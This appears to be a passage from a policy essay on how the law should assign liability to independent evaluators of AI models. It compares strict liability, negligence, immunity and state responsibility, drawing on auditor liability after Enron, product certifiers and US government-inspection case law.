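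Charging no fee removes only part of the problem. Transluce takes no money from OpenAI, but it could lose access to OpenAI's models, which may matter more to a research group than a fee. But a nonprofit whose staff joined because they worry about AI may be harder to influence than an accountant hoping to become a partner. The model leaves out such motives.

It also assumes that bad evaluations are deliberate. Pritchard argues that auditors who work closely with a client's managers come to share their outlook and make mistakes without noticing. The threat of damages does little to prevent such mistakes. Evaluators who spend months in a developer's offices might make the same kind of mistake, although working there lets them see much more than they could from outside.

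### Did weaker liability cause the failures?

The legal scholar John Coffee explains the audit failures of the late 1990s differently. In *Understanding Enron*, he treats the scandal as a textbook case of gatekeeper failure. In a 2002 interview with Multinational Monitor, he argued that auditors' legal risks had fallen just as their consulting income was rising.

Two legal changes had reduced auditors' risk of liability. In *Central Bank of Denver* (1994), the Supreme Court ruled that investors could not sue people who merely aided and abetted a securities fraud. In 1995 Congress passed the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act, which required investors to set out specific facts suggesting fraudulent intent before they could obtain the defendant's documents. The Act also introduced proportionate liability, which meant that a defendant that did not knowingly break the law would normally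 pay only its own share of the damages, even if the main wrongdoer was bankrupt.

Proportionate liability has two exceptions. Investors with a net worth under $200,000 who lost more than a tenth of it can recover in full from any liable defendant. If other defendants cannot pay, a defendant may also have to contribute up to an additional 50 percent of its own share. In the hypothetical case, if the evaluator bore 5 percent of the fault, its $25 million share could rise to at most $37.5 million if none of the victims qualified for full recovery. Under California's ordinary rules, it could owe $405 million.

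As evidence that auditors became more lenient, Coffee cites the number of companies that had to correct their published accounts. According to Knowledge at Wharton, these restatements averaged 49 a year from 1990 to 1997, and there were 156 in 2000. The increase is consistent with Coffee's explanation that deterrence fell, but it doesn't show that this was the main cause. Executives were also receiving far more of their pay in share options, which gave them reason to exaggerate profits, and the SEC was looking harder for accounting fraud. Restatement figures also leave out errors that nobody discovered.

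The courts narrowed investors' claims further after Enron. In March 2007 a federal appeals court rejected the investors' class action against banks that had not yet settled, because the banks had not themselves deceived the market. In *Stoneridge* (2008), the Supreme Court similarly ruled that investors could not sue companies over deceptive dealings with an issuer if the investors had not relied on those dealings. In *Janus* (2011), it held that only the person with ultimate authority over a false statement "makes" it. These rulings help bankers and lawyers who work behind the scenes more than auditors, who sign their own opinions. An AI evaluator that issues a certificate in its own name resembles an auditor in this respect. The rulings limit securities fraud claims and would not stop injured patients from suing for negligence.

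### Congress chose supervision

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of July 2002 left auditors' liability to investors largely unchanged. It created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which registers and inspects auditors and can fine them or bar them from practice. It also stopped auditors from selling their audit clients most kinds of consulting, such as designing accounting systems, and made independent directors responsible for hiring the auditor.

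The reforms were expensive. Pritchard cites a study by Susan Eldridge and Burch Kealey of 97 public companies, whose average audit fee rose from $3.5 million to $5.8 million. Eldridge and Kealey attributed the increase largely to a new requirement that auditors assess companies' internal controls. The board's chairman, William McDonough, blamed it partly on auditors doing excessive work for fear of lawsuits. Pritchard thinks it would be hard to separate the two causes.

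Pritchard concludes that investors should be able to sue an auditor for securities fraud only if it knew the accounts were false. Pritchard argues that the threat of huge damages adds little except cost, because the board inspects audits and independent directors choose the auditor. Even if that is right for auditors, it does not yet apply to AI, because no comparable board inspects AI evaluators' work. Brundage and colleagues have proposed one, but until something like it exists, immunity for careless evaluators would remove a restraint on them without replacing it.

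Supervision has not made audits reliable either. Coffee reports that audit regulators around the world found deficiencies in 40 percent of the audits they inspected in 2017, down from 47 percent in 2014. The overall failure rate is probably lower, because inspectors often choose the riskier audits and a deficient audit does not always mean the accounts are wrong. In 2018 American prosecutors charged several people over a scheme in which KPMG, another of the largest firms, obtained confidential information about which of its audits the board would inspect. Any future inspector of AI evaluators should keep its choice of cases secret and expect the evaluators to try to guess it.

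### What researchers have measured

Accounting researchers have tested whether legal risk changes what auditors do, partly by studying their warnings that a client may not survive another year. *Bankruptcies, Audit Reports, and the Reform Act* (Geiger and Raghunandan, 2001) found that auditors of companies that went bankrupt were less likely to have given such a warning after the 1995 Act than before it. *State Liability Regimes within the United States and Auditor Reporting* (Anantharaman, Pittman and Wans, 2016) found that auditors gave struggling clients more warnings in American states where the law let a wider range of outsiders sue the auditor.

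These results suggest that liability makes auditors more willing to give bad news, but they don't show that it makes auditors better at finding fraud. A warning protects the auditor in court, so some of the extra warnings may have been unnecessary. An AI evaluator under threat of liability might fill its reports with cautions that developers learn to ignore.

A British study gives less support to the idea that more liability improves audits. Clive Lennox and Bing Li (2012) followed audit firms that changed their legal form to protect partners' personal wealth from claims, and did not find that audit quality fell. But the firms could still be sued or lose their reputations, so the change removed only part of the threat.

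The evidence on fees is clearer. In *Litigation Risk and Audit Fees* (2002), Ananth Seetharaman, Ferdinand Gul and Stephen Lynn found that British auditors charged more when a British client sold securities in the United States, but not when it sold them in other foreign markets. This suggests that the extra fee reflected the risk of being sued in the United States, because the work of dealing with another country's rules should have raised fees in the other markets too.

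Auditors also avoid some risky clients. Jagan Krishnan and Jayanthi Krishnan (1997) found that clients whose auditors resigned carried a greater risk of lawsuits than clients who dismissed their auditors. A developer that several evaluators have refused may make its model safer, which would benefit the public, or it may find an evaluator with lower standards and fewer assets, as Vale eventually found a certifier for its dam.

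Reputation can matter even where lawsuits are rare. In *Audit Quality and Auditor Reputation* (2012), Douglas Skinner and Suraj Srinivasan studied ChuoAoyama, PwC's affiliate in Japan, where investors seldom sued auditors. In 2006 the Japanese regulator suspended the firm for two months over its audits of Kanebo, a cosmetics company that had committed a large fraud. About a quarter of ChuoAoyama's clients left, and the firm closed the next year. Clients could learn of the failure because a regulator investigated and announced a penalty. Nobody currently does that for AI evaluators, so lawsuits might be the main way their mistakes become public.

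Evidence from Andersen's clients is disputed. Paul Chaney and Kirk Philipich (2002) found that the clients' share prices fell in the days after Andersen admitted shredding Enron documents, which suggests that investors had lost faith in its audits. Karen Nelson, Richard Price and Brian Rountree (2008) argued that other news affecting the same companies could explain the fall.

Together, the studies suggest that liability would raise evaluators' fees and make them more cautious about what they sign and for whom. They are much weaker evidence that it would help evaluators find dangers they now miss. The studies concern firms with thousands of clients and well-established methods, so the size of any effect on AI evaluators is unknown.

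### Two proposals for limited strict liability

After Enron, some scholars concluded that negligence law was too weak. Proving that an auditor was careless takes years of argument over professional standards, and the auditor has most of the evidence. Strict liability would avoid that argument, but an auditor that had to cover every client's fraud in full could not stay in business. Frank Partnoy and Coffee each proposed strict liability with a limit on how much the auditor would have to pay.

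In *Strict Liability for Gatekeepers*, Partnoy (2004) proposes that an auditor pay a percentage of whatever its client pays investors in a settlement or judgment. The auditor and client would negotiate the percentage and publish it, subject to a legal minimum of perhaps 5 percent. Partnoy describes Coffee's proposal as making the auditor an insurer of its client's accounts, with liability capped at a multiple (such as ten times) of the highest annual revenue the auditor had recently received from that client.

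The table applies both limits to an AI evaluator with a $2 million fee, assuming the developer has to pay for all the harm and can afford to.

| Harm | Coffee's limit, at ten times the fee | Partnoy's minimum, at 5 percent |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $20 million | $2.5 million |
| $500 million | $20 million | $25 million |
| $5 billion | $20 million | $250 million |

Partnoy mainly objects that the payment in Coffee's version does not rise with the harm, so auditors would take too little care over the largest frauds. That objection is even stronger for AI, where the worst cases could be far more harmful than the typical one. Partnoy also points out that an auditor that suspects a client would want to charge more, but a higher fee would raise the limit on the auditor's liability. The parties would also argue over which payments count as revenue.

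Coffee worried that auditors would bargain their percentage down to the minimum, since only a few large firms compete and a client's managers may prefer an auditor with little to lose. Investors might also ignore the percentage during a boom. Partnoy replied that a single published number is easier to compare than the details of an audit, and that smaller firms could win business by offering a higher one.

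Coffee and Partnoy also disagreed about whether percentage-based liability would bankrupt auditors. Coffee gave examples of clients whose market value had fallen by tens of billions of dollars. Partnoy answered that settlements are much smaller than such losses. Excluding one settlement of $3.5 billion, the average securities class action settled for between $14.7 million and $24.3 million in each year from 2000 to 2002. The average audit fee in a study of 1,240 companies was $1.3 million, so ten times the fee would be $13 million. On those figures, an average case would not ruin a large auditor under either proposal. But the settlement averages leave out the largest case, so they don't show that a small AI evaluator would be safe, since one disaster could bankrupt it.

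Both limits would need changes to work well for AI. A limit of ten times the fee is zero if a nonprofit works for free. Five percent of the developer's payment is also zero if the developer has a legal defence, and very little if it is bankrupt. Victims most need another defendant in those two situations. Both proposals also assume that the client has committed a recognisable wrong, usually a false statement to investors. When a criminal misuses a model, the developer may have done nothing wrong, and legislators would have to decide what event makes the evaluator pay.

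### When evaluators cannot tell developers apart

Hamdani (2003), in *Gatekeeper Liability*, warns that strict liability may drive away honest clients. Gatekeepers will raise their fees to cover the damages they expect to pay. If they cannot tell honest clients from dishonest ones, they will charge everyone the same, so the honest clients will be paying for the others' misconduct.

Suppose ten developers each want an evaluation that costs $2 million to carry out. Nine are careful, and the evaluator expects to pay $200,000 in damages for each of them. The tenth is reckless and will cost the evaluator $10 million in damages. An evaluator that can't identify the reckless developer must charge all ten $3.18 million to break even. If a certificate is worth only $3 million to a careful developer, the nine will do without one. The evaluator then has to charge the reckless developer $12 million.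 Either that developer pays and is the only one with a certificate, or it refuses and no one buys an evaluation.

With better information, the evaluator could charge each careful developer $2.2 million and keep all nine. Hamdani accepts that liability also gives gatekeepers a reason to monitor their clients, which would help them tell careful clients from reckless ones. The danger is therefore greatest when evaluations are least informative. An evaluator that can't learn anything about whether a developer is reckless probably shouldn't be issuing certificates, so it would be good if some evaluators withdrew for this reason.

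The argument is weaker where the law requires a clearance, because careful developers cannot do without one. They would have to pay the higher fee, move abroad or give up the product, and small companies would find this hardest. It is also weaker under a negligence standard, since an evaluator that does its job properly should owe nothing for harm caused by a reckless client. Courts make mistakes, though, so a careful evaluator would still charge for the risk of losing a case it ought to win.

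### Langenbucher's case against strict liability for AI

Langenbucher thinks the usual objections to strict liability are stronger for AI evaluators. The standards are unsettled, so insurers and evaluators cannot predict who will win a lawsuit. Evaluators often see only part of a developer's data and systems, so they are not the ones who can prevent harm most cheaply. The public may read a narrow certificate as approval of the whole product. Fear of liability may also lead evaluators to recommend precautions that cost more than they are worth.

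The first objection is weaker than it looks, because a court applying strict liability does not have to decide what a careful evaluator would have done. Unsettled standards are therefore a bigger problem for negligence, which is partly why Partnoy favours strict liability. Langenbucher's examples mostly concern laws on matters such as discrimination in hiring and lending, where people disagree about whether any harm occurred. Vague standards would cause trouble in those cases under either rule, but nobody would dispute that the patients in the hypothetical case were injured.

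The point about access is stronger. Under strict liability, an evaluator that sees only what the developer shows it would be liable for harm arising from facts it couldn't check. That would encourage it to demand more access or refuse to sign, but a new evaluator with three possible clients has little leverage. With open-weight models, lack of control is a bigger problem than lack of access, because the evaluator would be liable for harm done by criminals whom nobody can cut off from the model.

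A clear statement of what the evaluator tested would reduce public misunderstanding, and legislators could limit liability to the dangers the evaluator agreed to look for. Even then, strict liability would make a small evaluator pay for attacks that no available test could have predicted, and the evaluator could not spread that cost over thousands of clients as a large audit firm can. This is the best reason to agree with Langenbucher, but it is not an argument against liability for negligence, which would not cover such attacks.

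Whichever rule applies, a small evaluator cannot lose more than it owns. If it has $5 million, it can lose no more to a $500 million claim than to a $50 million one. Raising damages above what it owns would therefore not make it more careful unless someone else, such as an insurer, would have to pay them and insisted on better testing.

### From five firms to four

Andersen's clients and many of its staff moved to rival firms within months, so companies could still get their accounts audited, but they had less choice. Four firms now audited nearly all large American companies, and a company that bought consulting from two of them might have only two possible auditors left.

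The authorities also became more reluctant to risk losing another firm. In 2005 KPMG admitted that it had helped wealthy clients evade taxes through fraudulent shelters. Prosecutors agreed to defer the charge against the firm in return for $456 million and outside monitoring, and later dropped it. Many observers thought that Andersen's collapse had influenced the prosecutors. When only a few firms can do a job, they know that the authorities will find it hard to impose a penalty that would close one of them.

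The same problem could arise sooner in AI, where only a few groups have the skills and access to evaluate the most capable models. Under the FRONTIER Act, the main penalty for an IVO that fails in its duties would be the loss of its licence, which an official might hesitate to impose if the remaining IVOs could not take over its work. Fines, a temporary ban on new clients, or a ban on the individuals responsible would be easier to impose. Damages can also be less than the evaluator's whole worth, but only if they are capped. The rating agencies' refusal to accept liability in 2010 shows the other risk, that the few firms in a market may all withdraw at once.

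Legislators could try to increase the number of evaluators. Coffee reports that in 2018 Britain's competition authority proposed making large companies use two auditors, at least one from outside the four biggest firms, so that smaller rivals could gain experience. A developer could likewise hire an established evaluator and a newer one. But *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (2017) warns that several gatekeepers working on the same transaction may leave gaps between them. Each of two AI evaluators might assume that the other had run the test missing from the hypothetical case, and each would later blame the other in court. A developer that hires two should assign each test to a named evaluator before work begins.

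## Choose between liability, immunity and state responsibility

The threat of damages would probably make evaluators more cautious and more expensive, and it might lead some to stop doing the work. A legislature has to choose whether to make evaluators pay whenever a model they cleared causes harm, give them full immunity, adopt a rule in between, or have the state pay in their place.

### Suits by developers and suits by victims

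An evaluator that asks for legal protection may be worried about being sued by a developer whose model it refused to clear, or by people injured by a model it cleared. Legislators should deal with these risks separately, because protection from developers' lawsuits makes it easier to refuse clearance, while protection from victims' lawsuits makes it easier to grant it. Evaluators that depend on developers for fees or access already have plenty of reason to grant clearance.

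Much of the support for protecting AI evaluators concerns retaliation by the developers they audit. Brundage and colleagues discuss auditors' liability in general terms, but their example is an audited company that sues over honest findings after a public backlash or a fall in its share price. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises the US president on internet policy, heard similar worries when it asked for comments on AI accountability. Its *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024) quotes Mozilla's audit-tools project, which wanted safe harbours against retaliation when outside auditors publish unfavourable results.

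Legislators can meet this concern without changing victims' rights. They could stop a developer from suing an evaluator over good-faith findings, and from cutting off the evaluator's access in retaliation. The developer should still be able to sue if the evaluator skipped a test it had been paid to run. Haykel describes a similar division for developers, who could be immune from claims by customers that chose their product but not from claims by bystanders who never agreed to the risk. The FRONTIER Act's immunity for IVOs, by contrast, appears to cover developers' claims as well as victims'.

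### Six rules for the same loss

Suppose the victims in the hypothetical case have proved that the evaluator owed them a duty and that its carelessness caused the whole $500 million loss. The criminal has no money and the developer is bankrupt. The evaluator and its insurer can pay $50 million between them. The table shows who would bear the loss under six rules, and what would happen if the evaluator had run every sensible test and still missed the danger.

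| Rule | Who bears the loss after the careless omission | Who bears it if the evaluator was careful | What the rule rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | Evaluator $50 million, victims $450 million | The same | Clearing fewer models, or having little to lose |
| Ordinary negligence | Evaluator $50 million, victims $450 million | Victims | Running the tests a reasonable evaluator would run |
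| Liability only for gross negligence or bad faith | Victims, unless the omission was extreme or dishonest | Victims | Avoiding the worst failures |
| Immunity for following an approved method and disclosing limits | Evaluator $50 million and victims $450 million if the method required the test; otherwise victims | Victims, if it met the conditions | Following the method and admitting what it misses |
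| Full immunity | Victims | Victims | Whatever clients and regulators demand |
| The state answers for the evaluator | Taxpayers, less anything the state recovers from the evaluator | Victims, unless the state pays without proof of fault | Depends on whether the state recovers its money |

Moving from strict liability to full immunity shifts only $50 million of the loss, because the evaluator's own money and insurance cover no more than that. Victims would bear at least 90 percent of the loss under any rule that relies on those funds, and only the state could compensate them in full.

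#### Strict liability and negligence

Strict liability has practical advantages, which Langenbucher describes for financial gatekeepers. The claim belongs to outsiders, so the client cannot bargain it away. Those outsiders may also be more willing to sue than a client that benefited from the gatekeeper's leniency.

For a small evaluator, though, strict liability may raise costs without leading to more testing. Suppose a $60,000 test would reduce the chance that a clearance leads to a $500 million attack from 0.5 percent to 0.3 percent. On average, the test saves the public 0.2 percent of $500 million, or $1 million. The evaluator can lose only $50 million, so the test saves it 0.2 percent of that, or $100,000. Because this is more than the test costs, the evaluator has a reason to run it under either strict liability or negligence, assuming that courts judge care and causation correctly.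 Under strict liability, it would also expect to pay 0.3 percent of $50 million, or $150,000, for attacks that the test would not have prevented, and it would have to add that sum to its fee even though its testing would be no better. Under full immunity, it saves $60,000 by skipping the test.

The same figures show a weakness in both kinds of liability. If the test cost $200,000, it would still be well worth running for the public's sake, but an evaluator that considered only the damages it might have to pay would skip it. A regulator or an insurer would have to require it.

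Strict liability also rewards an evaluator for inventing a test that no court would have known to demand, a benefit the calculation leaves out. Such tests could be valuable in so young a field, but few small evaluators could afford much research just because it might prevent a lawsuit years later.

#### Gross negligence and bad faith

Gross negligence usually means an extreme departure from ordinary care, though courts define it differently. Forgetting one test among fifty might be ordinary carelessness, but dropping the most important test because the client was in a hurry looks much more like gross negligence. Under this rule, whether the victims could recover damages would depend on why the evaluator in the hypothetical case left out the test.

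Germany used the distinction when it reformed auditors' liability after the payments company Wirecard collapsed. Langenbucher explains that the new law raised the caps on what an auditor owes the company that hired it, and removed them for gross negligence. The law gave outsiders no new right to sue. An evaluator under a similar law could face a large claim from the developer while the injured patients gained nothing.

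Another drawback of a rule that depends on bad faith is that victims must prove what the evaluator's staff knew. The best evidence in the Brumadinho case is an email in which an engineer doubted that the firm could sign the declaration. If firms were liable only for known wrongdoing, their lawyers might advise engineers not to put such doubts in writing. An ordinary negligence rule reduces this problem because a firm can be liable for what it should have known.

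#### Immunity with conditions

An evaluator that follows a recognised standard already has a good defence under ordinary negligence law. Conditional immunity would make that defence conclusive. A regulator would approve a method, and an evaluator that followed it and disclosed its limits would not be liable if the model later caused harm.

American law treats some defence contractors this way. *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988) concerned a Marine helicopter co-pilot who drowned after a crash at sea, allegedly because the escape hatch opened outwards against the water. The Supreme Court held that a manufacturer of military equipment is not liable for a design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the manufacturer warned the government of any dangers it knew about and the government did not. The last condition would be especially useful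 for AI, because approved evaluation methods soon go out of date. Without a duty to warn, an evaluator could escape liability by following an approved method that it knew criminals had found a way round.

Conditional immunity would not end litigation. Brundage and colleagues accept that somebody may have to decide after a dispute arises whether an evaluator met the conditions. Victims would then argue about whether the evaluator followed the required method instead of whether it was careful. A court should find that easier to decide if the method is specific. If the method requires only "appropriate" testing, the court would again have to decide what a reasonable evaluator would have done.

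### What full immunity would cost

The simplest objection to full immunity is that an evaluator could skip the $60,000 test and keep the money. Supporters can answer that the evaluator might still lose its reputation or, under the FRONTIER Act, its licence. But an official may hesitate to close one of the few evaluators available, and also needs to find out what went wrong. Lawsuits can help uncover this, because victims who sue can demand the evaluator's working papers and their lawyers have a strong financial reason to read them. If immunity ends the case at the start, those papers may stay private.

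Immunity would also leave victims unpaid. The hypothetical evaluator could cover no more than a tenth of the loss, but its $50 million would still provide $500,000 each for 100 badly injured patients. A legislature could require that people with physical injuries be paid before the hospital is compensated for lost income. The shortfall is a reason to require more insurance, but it does little to justify immunity.

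The most serious danger arises when a legislature also protects the developer. Fathom's *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI* suggests that a state could let certifiers grant the companies they certify protection from tort claims, much as early versions of SB 813 would have done. If the developer in the hypothetical case had that protection under state law and the evaluator had immunity under a federal statute, the victims could sue only the criminal, even though both legislatures had reasonable aims.

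Underwriters Laboratories (UL), which Fathom cites as a precedent for private certification, is a poor precedent for this arrangement because a UL listing did not protect manufacturers from liability. Allen Hempstead sued both UL and the manufacturer of the exploding fire extinguisher.

Brundage and colleagues use the term "liability gap" for cases where neither the developer nor the auditor is liable for harm within the scope of the audit. They also think the case for shielding developers is strongest when a user knowingly misuses a model in a way that even the best practices could not plausibly have prevented. If legislators accept that argument and also give evaluators immunity, a gap would be most likely in cases of criminal misuse. Even a narrow shield for developers would need careful drafting, because a careless evaluator might have misjudged whether best practices could have prevented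 the attack.

Fathom's co-founder, Andrew Freedman, told Axios that certification "creates a system of less risk than the industry standard". That may be true of the average model, but a lower average risk does not help someone who has already been injured, and broad protection from liability removes one reason to keep the risk low. Legislators could leave victims someone to sue by removing a developer's protection whenever its evaluator is immune. They could also make the developer liable for the carelessness of the evaluator it hired, though that would not help victims of a bankrupt developer.

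### What immunity might achieve

#### More evaluators

The main argument for immunity is that people with the right skills may otherwise refuse the work. In *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance*, Ema, Sato and colleagues (2023) imagine an auditor that gives a clean opinion on the safety of a self-driving car's AI, after which the AI causes an accident. They warn that very few people would do such audits if the legal burden were too heavy, and suggest considering an exemption or an insurance scheme. Several of the contributors worked for Deloitte's Japanese arm, so they knew the audit business but also had a stake in whether auditors are liable. Brundage and colleagues add that auditors have far less money than developers and may turn down the highest-risk systems, where outside testing would do the most good.

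In 2010, the rating agencies showed that a few firms can jointly refuse a new liability. Other testers have kept working despite the risk of lawsuits. UL still tests products almost sixty years after the ruling in Hempstead's case, and its commercial arm listed its shares in New York in 2024. In *Perrett v Collins* (1998), the English Court of Appeal held that an inspector and a flying association owed a duty of care to a passenger hurt in a home-built aircraft they had passed as fit to fly. The association, now called the Light Aircraft Association, still oversees such inspections.

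These organizations can spread the cost of a claim over thousands of products or members, which an AI evaluator with four clients cannot do. That is a good reason to limit how much a small evaluator can lose, or to help it buy insurance, as Ema and colleagues suggest, but a weaker reason to excuse carelessness. Immunity would also attract some firms because they did not expect to do the work well.

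#### Protection from unsettled standards

Evaluators also argue that a court judging with hindsight cannot be fair to them before anyone has agreed on how to do the job.

This argument is strongest when an attack uses a method nobody had thought of. It does not help an evaluator that skipped a test it had promised to run, or that reported a result it never obtained. A court can see that either is wrong without a professional consensus. Full immunity would excuse these failures along with the difficult cases.

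Immunity might also slow the development of standards, because evaluators would have less need of an agreed list of tests to defend themselves. Courts would not produce such a list quickly either. The French courts took almost ten years after the first ruling against TÜV Rheinland to settle whether it had been at fault. Conditional immunity has the advantage of giving evaluators a reason to help a regulator write the testing method now, though the regulator would have to make sure that they did not write an easy one.

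#### Fewer defensive refusals

An evaluator can do harm by refusing to clear a safe model. If the model would have helped doctors diagnose an illness sooner, some patients will suffer from the delay, but they will never know they had reason to complain. The victims of a wrongful clearance can sue, so an evaluator that thinks only about lawsuits will refuse too often.

A paying client puts pressure on an evaluator to clear its model, because it can take its business to a more lenient evaluator. Liability to victims may usefully counter that pressure, although the two are unlikely to balance exactly. The case for protecting evaluators from liability is stronger when they do not depend on the client's money. A government laboratory has little to gain from approving a model, so fear of liability might make it refuse almost everything.

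#### Fairness when the law demands a judgement

The FRONTIER Act would require an IVO to weigh a model's benefits against its catastrophic risk, and nobody knows how to measure either well. It seems unfair to demand an answer and then punish an honest mistake. The Future Society, a policy group, told NTIA that shifting absolute liability to auditors would be based on the false assumption that they could audit for novel risks.

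The bill requires very large developers to hire an evaluator, but becoming one is voluntary. An IVO applies for its licence and charges for its work. Still, the mandate would fail if no competent group applied. Legislators could answer the complaint by shielding evaluators from liability for the judgement that nobody can yet make reliably, while leaving them liable if they skipped the steps meant to inform it. The US Supreme Court has made a similar distinction for government inspectors.

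### When the government is the evaluator

The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the United States for its employees' carelessness, much as they could sue a private person. One exception bars claims over a "discretionary function", even if officials abused their discretion. Two cases about government approval of dangerous products show how broadly the exception applies.

In *United States v. Varig Airlines* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court decided claims against the government over two aircraft fires. In 1973, smoke and toxic gases from a lavatory fire killed 124 of the 135 people on a Boeing 707. Families of the dead argued that the lavatory's waste bin did not meet federal fire rules, and that the government had been careless in certifying the design in 1958. The other claims concerned an air-taxi plane that had crashed after a fire, killing four people. A trial judge had blamed the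 plane's cabin heater, whose installation the government had approved. The appeals court had allowed both sets of claims under the "Good Samaritan" principle in section 324A of the Restatement, the same rule that victims would use against a private AI evaluator.

The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claims. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had fewer than 400 engineers to review aircraft, while one manufacturer estimated that it would submit about 300,000 drawings and changes for a single new wide-body model. The agency therefore left manufacturers to do the full inspection and only spot-checked their work. The Court held that this was a policy decision about how to use limited staff, and that inspectors also made policy judgements when they chose what to check. It said the agency had a duty to promote air safety, "not to insure it". There was no evidence that an inspector had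 ever looked at the waste bin or the heater.

The U.S. Supreme Court limited this protection in *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988). Kevan Berkovitz was two months old when he took a dose of oral polio vaccine in 1979. Within a month he had severe polio, which left him almost completely paralysed and unable to breathe without a respirator. His family alleged that officials had licensed the vaccine without receiving the required test data, and had later released a batch they knew did not meet safety standards.

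The Court unanimously rejected the government's argument that the exception covered everything a regulatory agency did. If a law or regulation specifies exactly what an official must do, the official has no discretion for the exception to protect. The family could therefore sue over a licence granted without the required data. If officials had done the required work but reached the wrong conclusion, immunity would depend on whether they had made a policy judgement or only applied scientific standards. The Court left that question to the trial judge.

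Aircraft certification has stayed largely protected from lawsuits. In *Holbrook v. United States* (2012), a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of a claim over an FAA inspector's certification of an aircraft. Rice (1985) complained that the Supreme Court's ruling in *United States v. Varig* had added to the confusion about when people could sue over careless federal inspections. *Berkovitz* removed some of that confusion, but a claimant still has to identify a specific instruction that the inspector disobeyed.

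If government staff at CAISI had tested the model in the hypothetical case and left out the same test, the victims would probably lose. CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements, and no statute appears to specify which tests its staff must run. The result could change if Congress required a test on retrained copies of every open-weight model and CAISI approved a model without that test. The victims could then overcome the immunity, but they would still have to prove duty and causation. They would also have to base their claim on the missing test, not on the report's wording, because the Act separately bars claims for misrepresentation.

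The main reason for protecting the FAA does not apply well to a private evaluator. FAA officials had to divide a fixed number of engineers among many public tasks, and the Court did not want judges to second-guess their choices. A private evaluator chooses its clients and sets its fee. If $2 million is not enough to test a model properly, it can ask for a higher fee or decline the job.

The distinction in *Berkovitz* would work better. A statute could protect an evaluator's honest weighing of benefits against risks, but not its failure to run a required test. The evaluator in the hypothetical case would then be liable if the statute or an official standard had listed the missing test. Legislators should expect this approach to give evaluators a reason to lobby for vague instructions, which are hard to disobey. The FAA escaped liability partly because its rules left so much open.

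### Approved protection against terrorism

Congress has already offered private companies conditional protection from liability. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, it worried that fear of ruinous lawsuits would keep businesses from selling security products. The SAFETY Act of 2002 lets the Department of Homeland Security approve anti-terrorism products and services in advance. If an attack follows, the approved seller can be sued only in federal court, owes no punitive damages, and is liable for no more than the insurance the department required it to carry.

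A seller can get a higher level of approval if the department finds that its product works as intended and is safe. The seller is then presumed to have a complete defence, and victims can rebut that presumption only by showing fraud or wilful misconduct in what the seller told the department.

An AI evaluator might qualify for this protection. Under the department's rules, threat assessments and vulnerability studies can count as technology, and testing whether a model helps terrorists resembles both. But the protection applies only if the Secretary of Homeland Security decides that an act of terrorism took place, and shutting down a hospital for ransom may not meet the definition. If the Secretary decided that the hypothetical attack was terrorism, an evaluator with basic approval and $50 million of required insurance would owe at most $50 million. With the higher approval, it might owe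 nothing, although the victims could argue that the evaluation was not the service the department had approved because of the missing test.

Courts have rarely tested the Act. In October 2017 a gunman in a Las Vegas hotel fired on a music festival below, killing 60 people. In 2018 the hotel's owner, MGM Resorts, asked federal courts to declare that it was not liable to more than 1,000 victims because the festival's security contractor had SAFETY Act approval. The move caused public outrage. MGM later settled for $800 million, mostly paid by its insurers, so no court decided whether the Act protected it. The Secretary had never declared the shooting an act of terrorism.

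For AI, the SAFETY Act's best feature is that the government examines a particular product or service before protecting it, whereas the FRONTIER Act would protect a licensed organization even when it did an assessment badly. Basic approval under the SAFETY Act also leaves victims with an insured sum to claim, while the FRONTIER Act would bar most victims from claiming anything. The weakness of both laws is that protection depends on how officials or judges classify the disaster afterwards, so an evaluator deciding whether to accept a job cannot know whether an attack it fails to prevent will qualify.

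### When the state pays

In Germany, the state is liable for the acts of some private inspectors. According to Langenbucher, a TÜV inspector who checks whether a car is roadworthy exercises delegated public authority, so an injured person's claim is against the state under Article 34 of the German constitution. When TÜV certifies a product as a notified body, it acts as a private contractor, and the state is not liable. Ms Schmitt, the German patient with PIP implants, therefore had to sue TÜV Rheinland itself.

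The difference comes from whether the law gives the inspector public authority. The inspector's work hardly explains it, since both approvals are compulsory. A car cannot stay on the road without passing its inspection, and PIP could not sell its implants without TÜV's certificate. A German legislature that wanted the state to answer for AI evaluators could give them public authority too. Under the AI Act's present rules for notified bodies, they would most likely remain private contractors.

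State liability is also limited. Langenbucher notes that the claimant must usually have no other source of compensation, such as an insurer, and must show that the official's duty existed to protect people like the claimant. Courts have often held that a duty served only a general interest. Legislatures can also exempt an authority from liability, as Germany has done for its financial regulator. A government that feared claims over AI could do the same for its evaluators.

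State responsibility would serve victims best if it worked, because a state can pay $500 million and a small evaluator can't. But if the state absorbs the loss, the evaluator has no more reason to be careful than it would under full immunity. German rules address this for vehicle inspections by requiring inspection organizations to reimburse the state for the claims it pays and to carry insurance to cover this. The injured person can then collect from the state, which is better placed to pursue the inspector.

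Taxpayers could reasonably object to insuring wealthy AI companies. A compensation fund that developers pay for would answer that objection. Haykel points to the American programme for vaccine injuries, which has paid more than $4 billion since the 1980s without requiring proof of fault. He also says that nobody has enough data to set the contributions for a similar AI fund, that the safest developers may stay out if it is voluntary, and that those that join may take less care once the fund pays for their mistakes.

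Haykel writes about smaller and more frequent harms by AI agents, such as unauthorised purchases. A fund for rare disasters would have even less data, and a single attack could empty it. Legislators could keep developers from opting out by charging a levy on every compulsory clearance. They could limit carelessness by letting the fund recover money from an evaluator that skipped a required test. With those changes, the fund would supplement negligence liability instead of replacing it.

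### Who supports what

Few people have taken a clear position on whether victims should be able to sue an AI evaluator. NTIA asked whether an auditor that does a bad audit should be accountable only to its client or also to the public, but left the question open. Only a small minority of its commenters discussed safe harbours.

The Future Society came closest to supporting victims' claims. It wanted developers, deployers and auditors to share liability, so that each had a reason to be careful. It also warned of "liability-washing", in which a company commissions an outside audit to escape responsibility. Global Partners Digital, a human rights group, said liability waivers did not seem appropriate. Senator Dick Durbin, a Democrat from Illinois, urged officials to resist exemptions for people who develop, deploy and use AI, but the passage NTIA quotes does not mention auditors.

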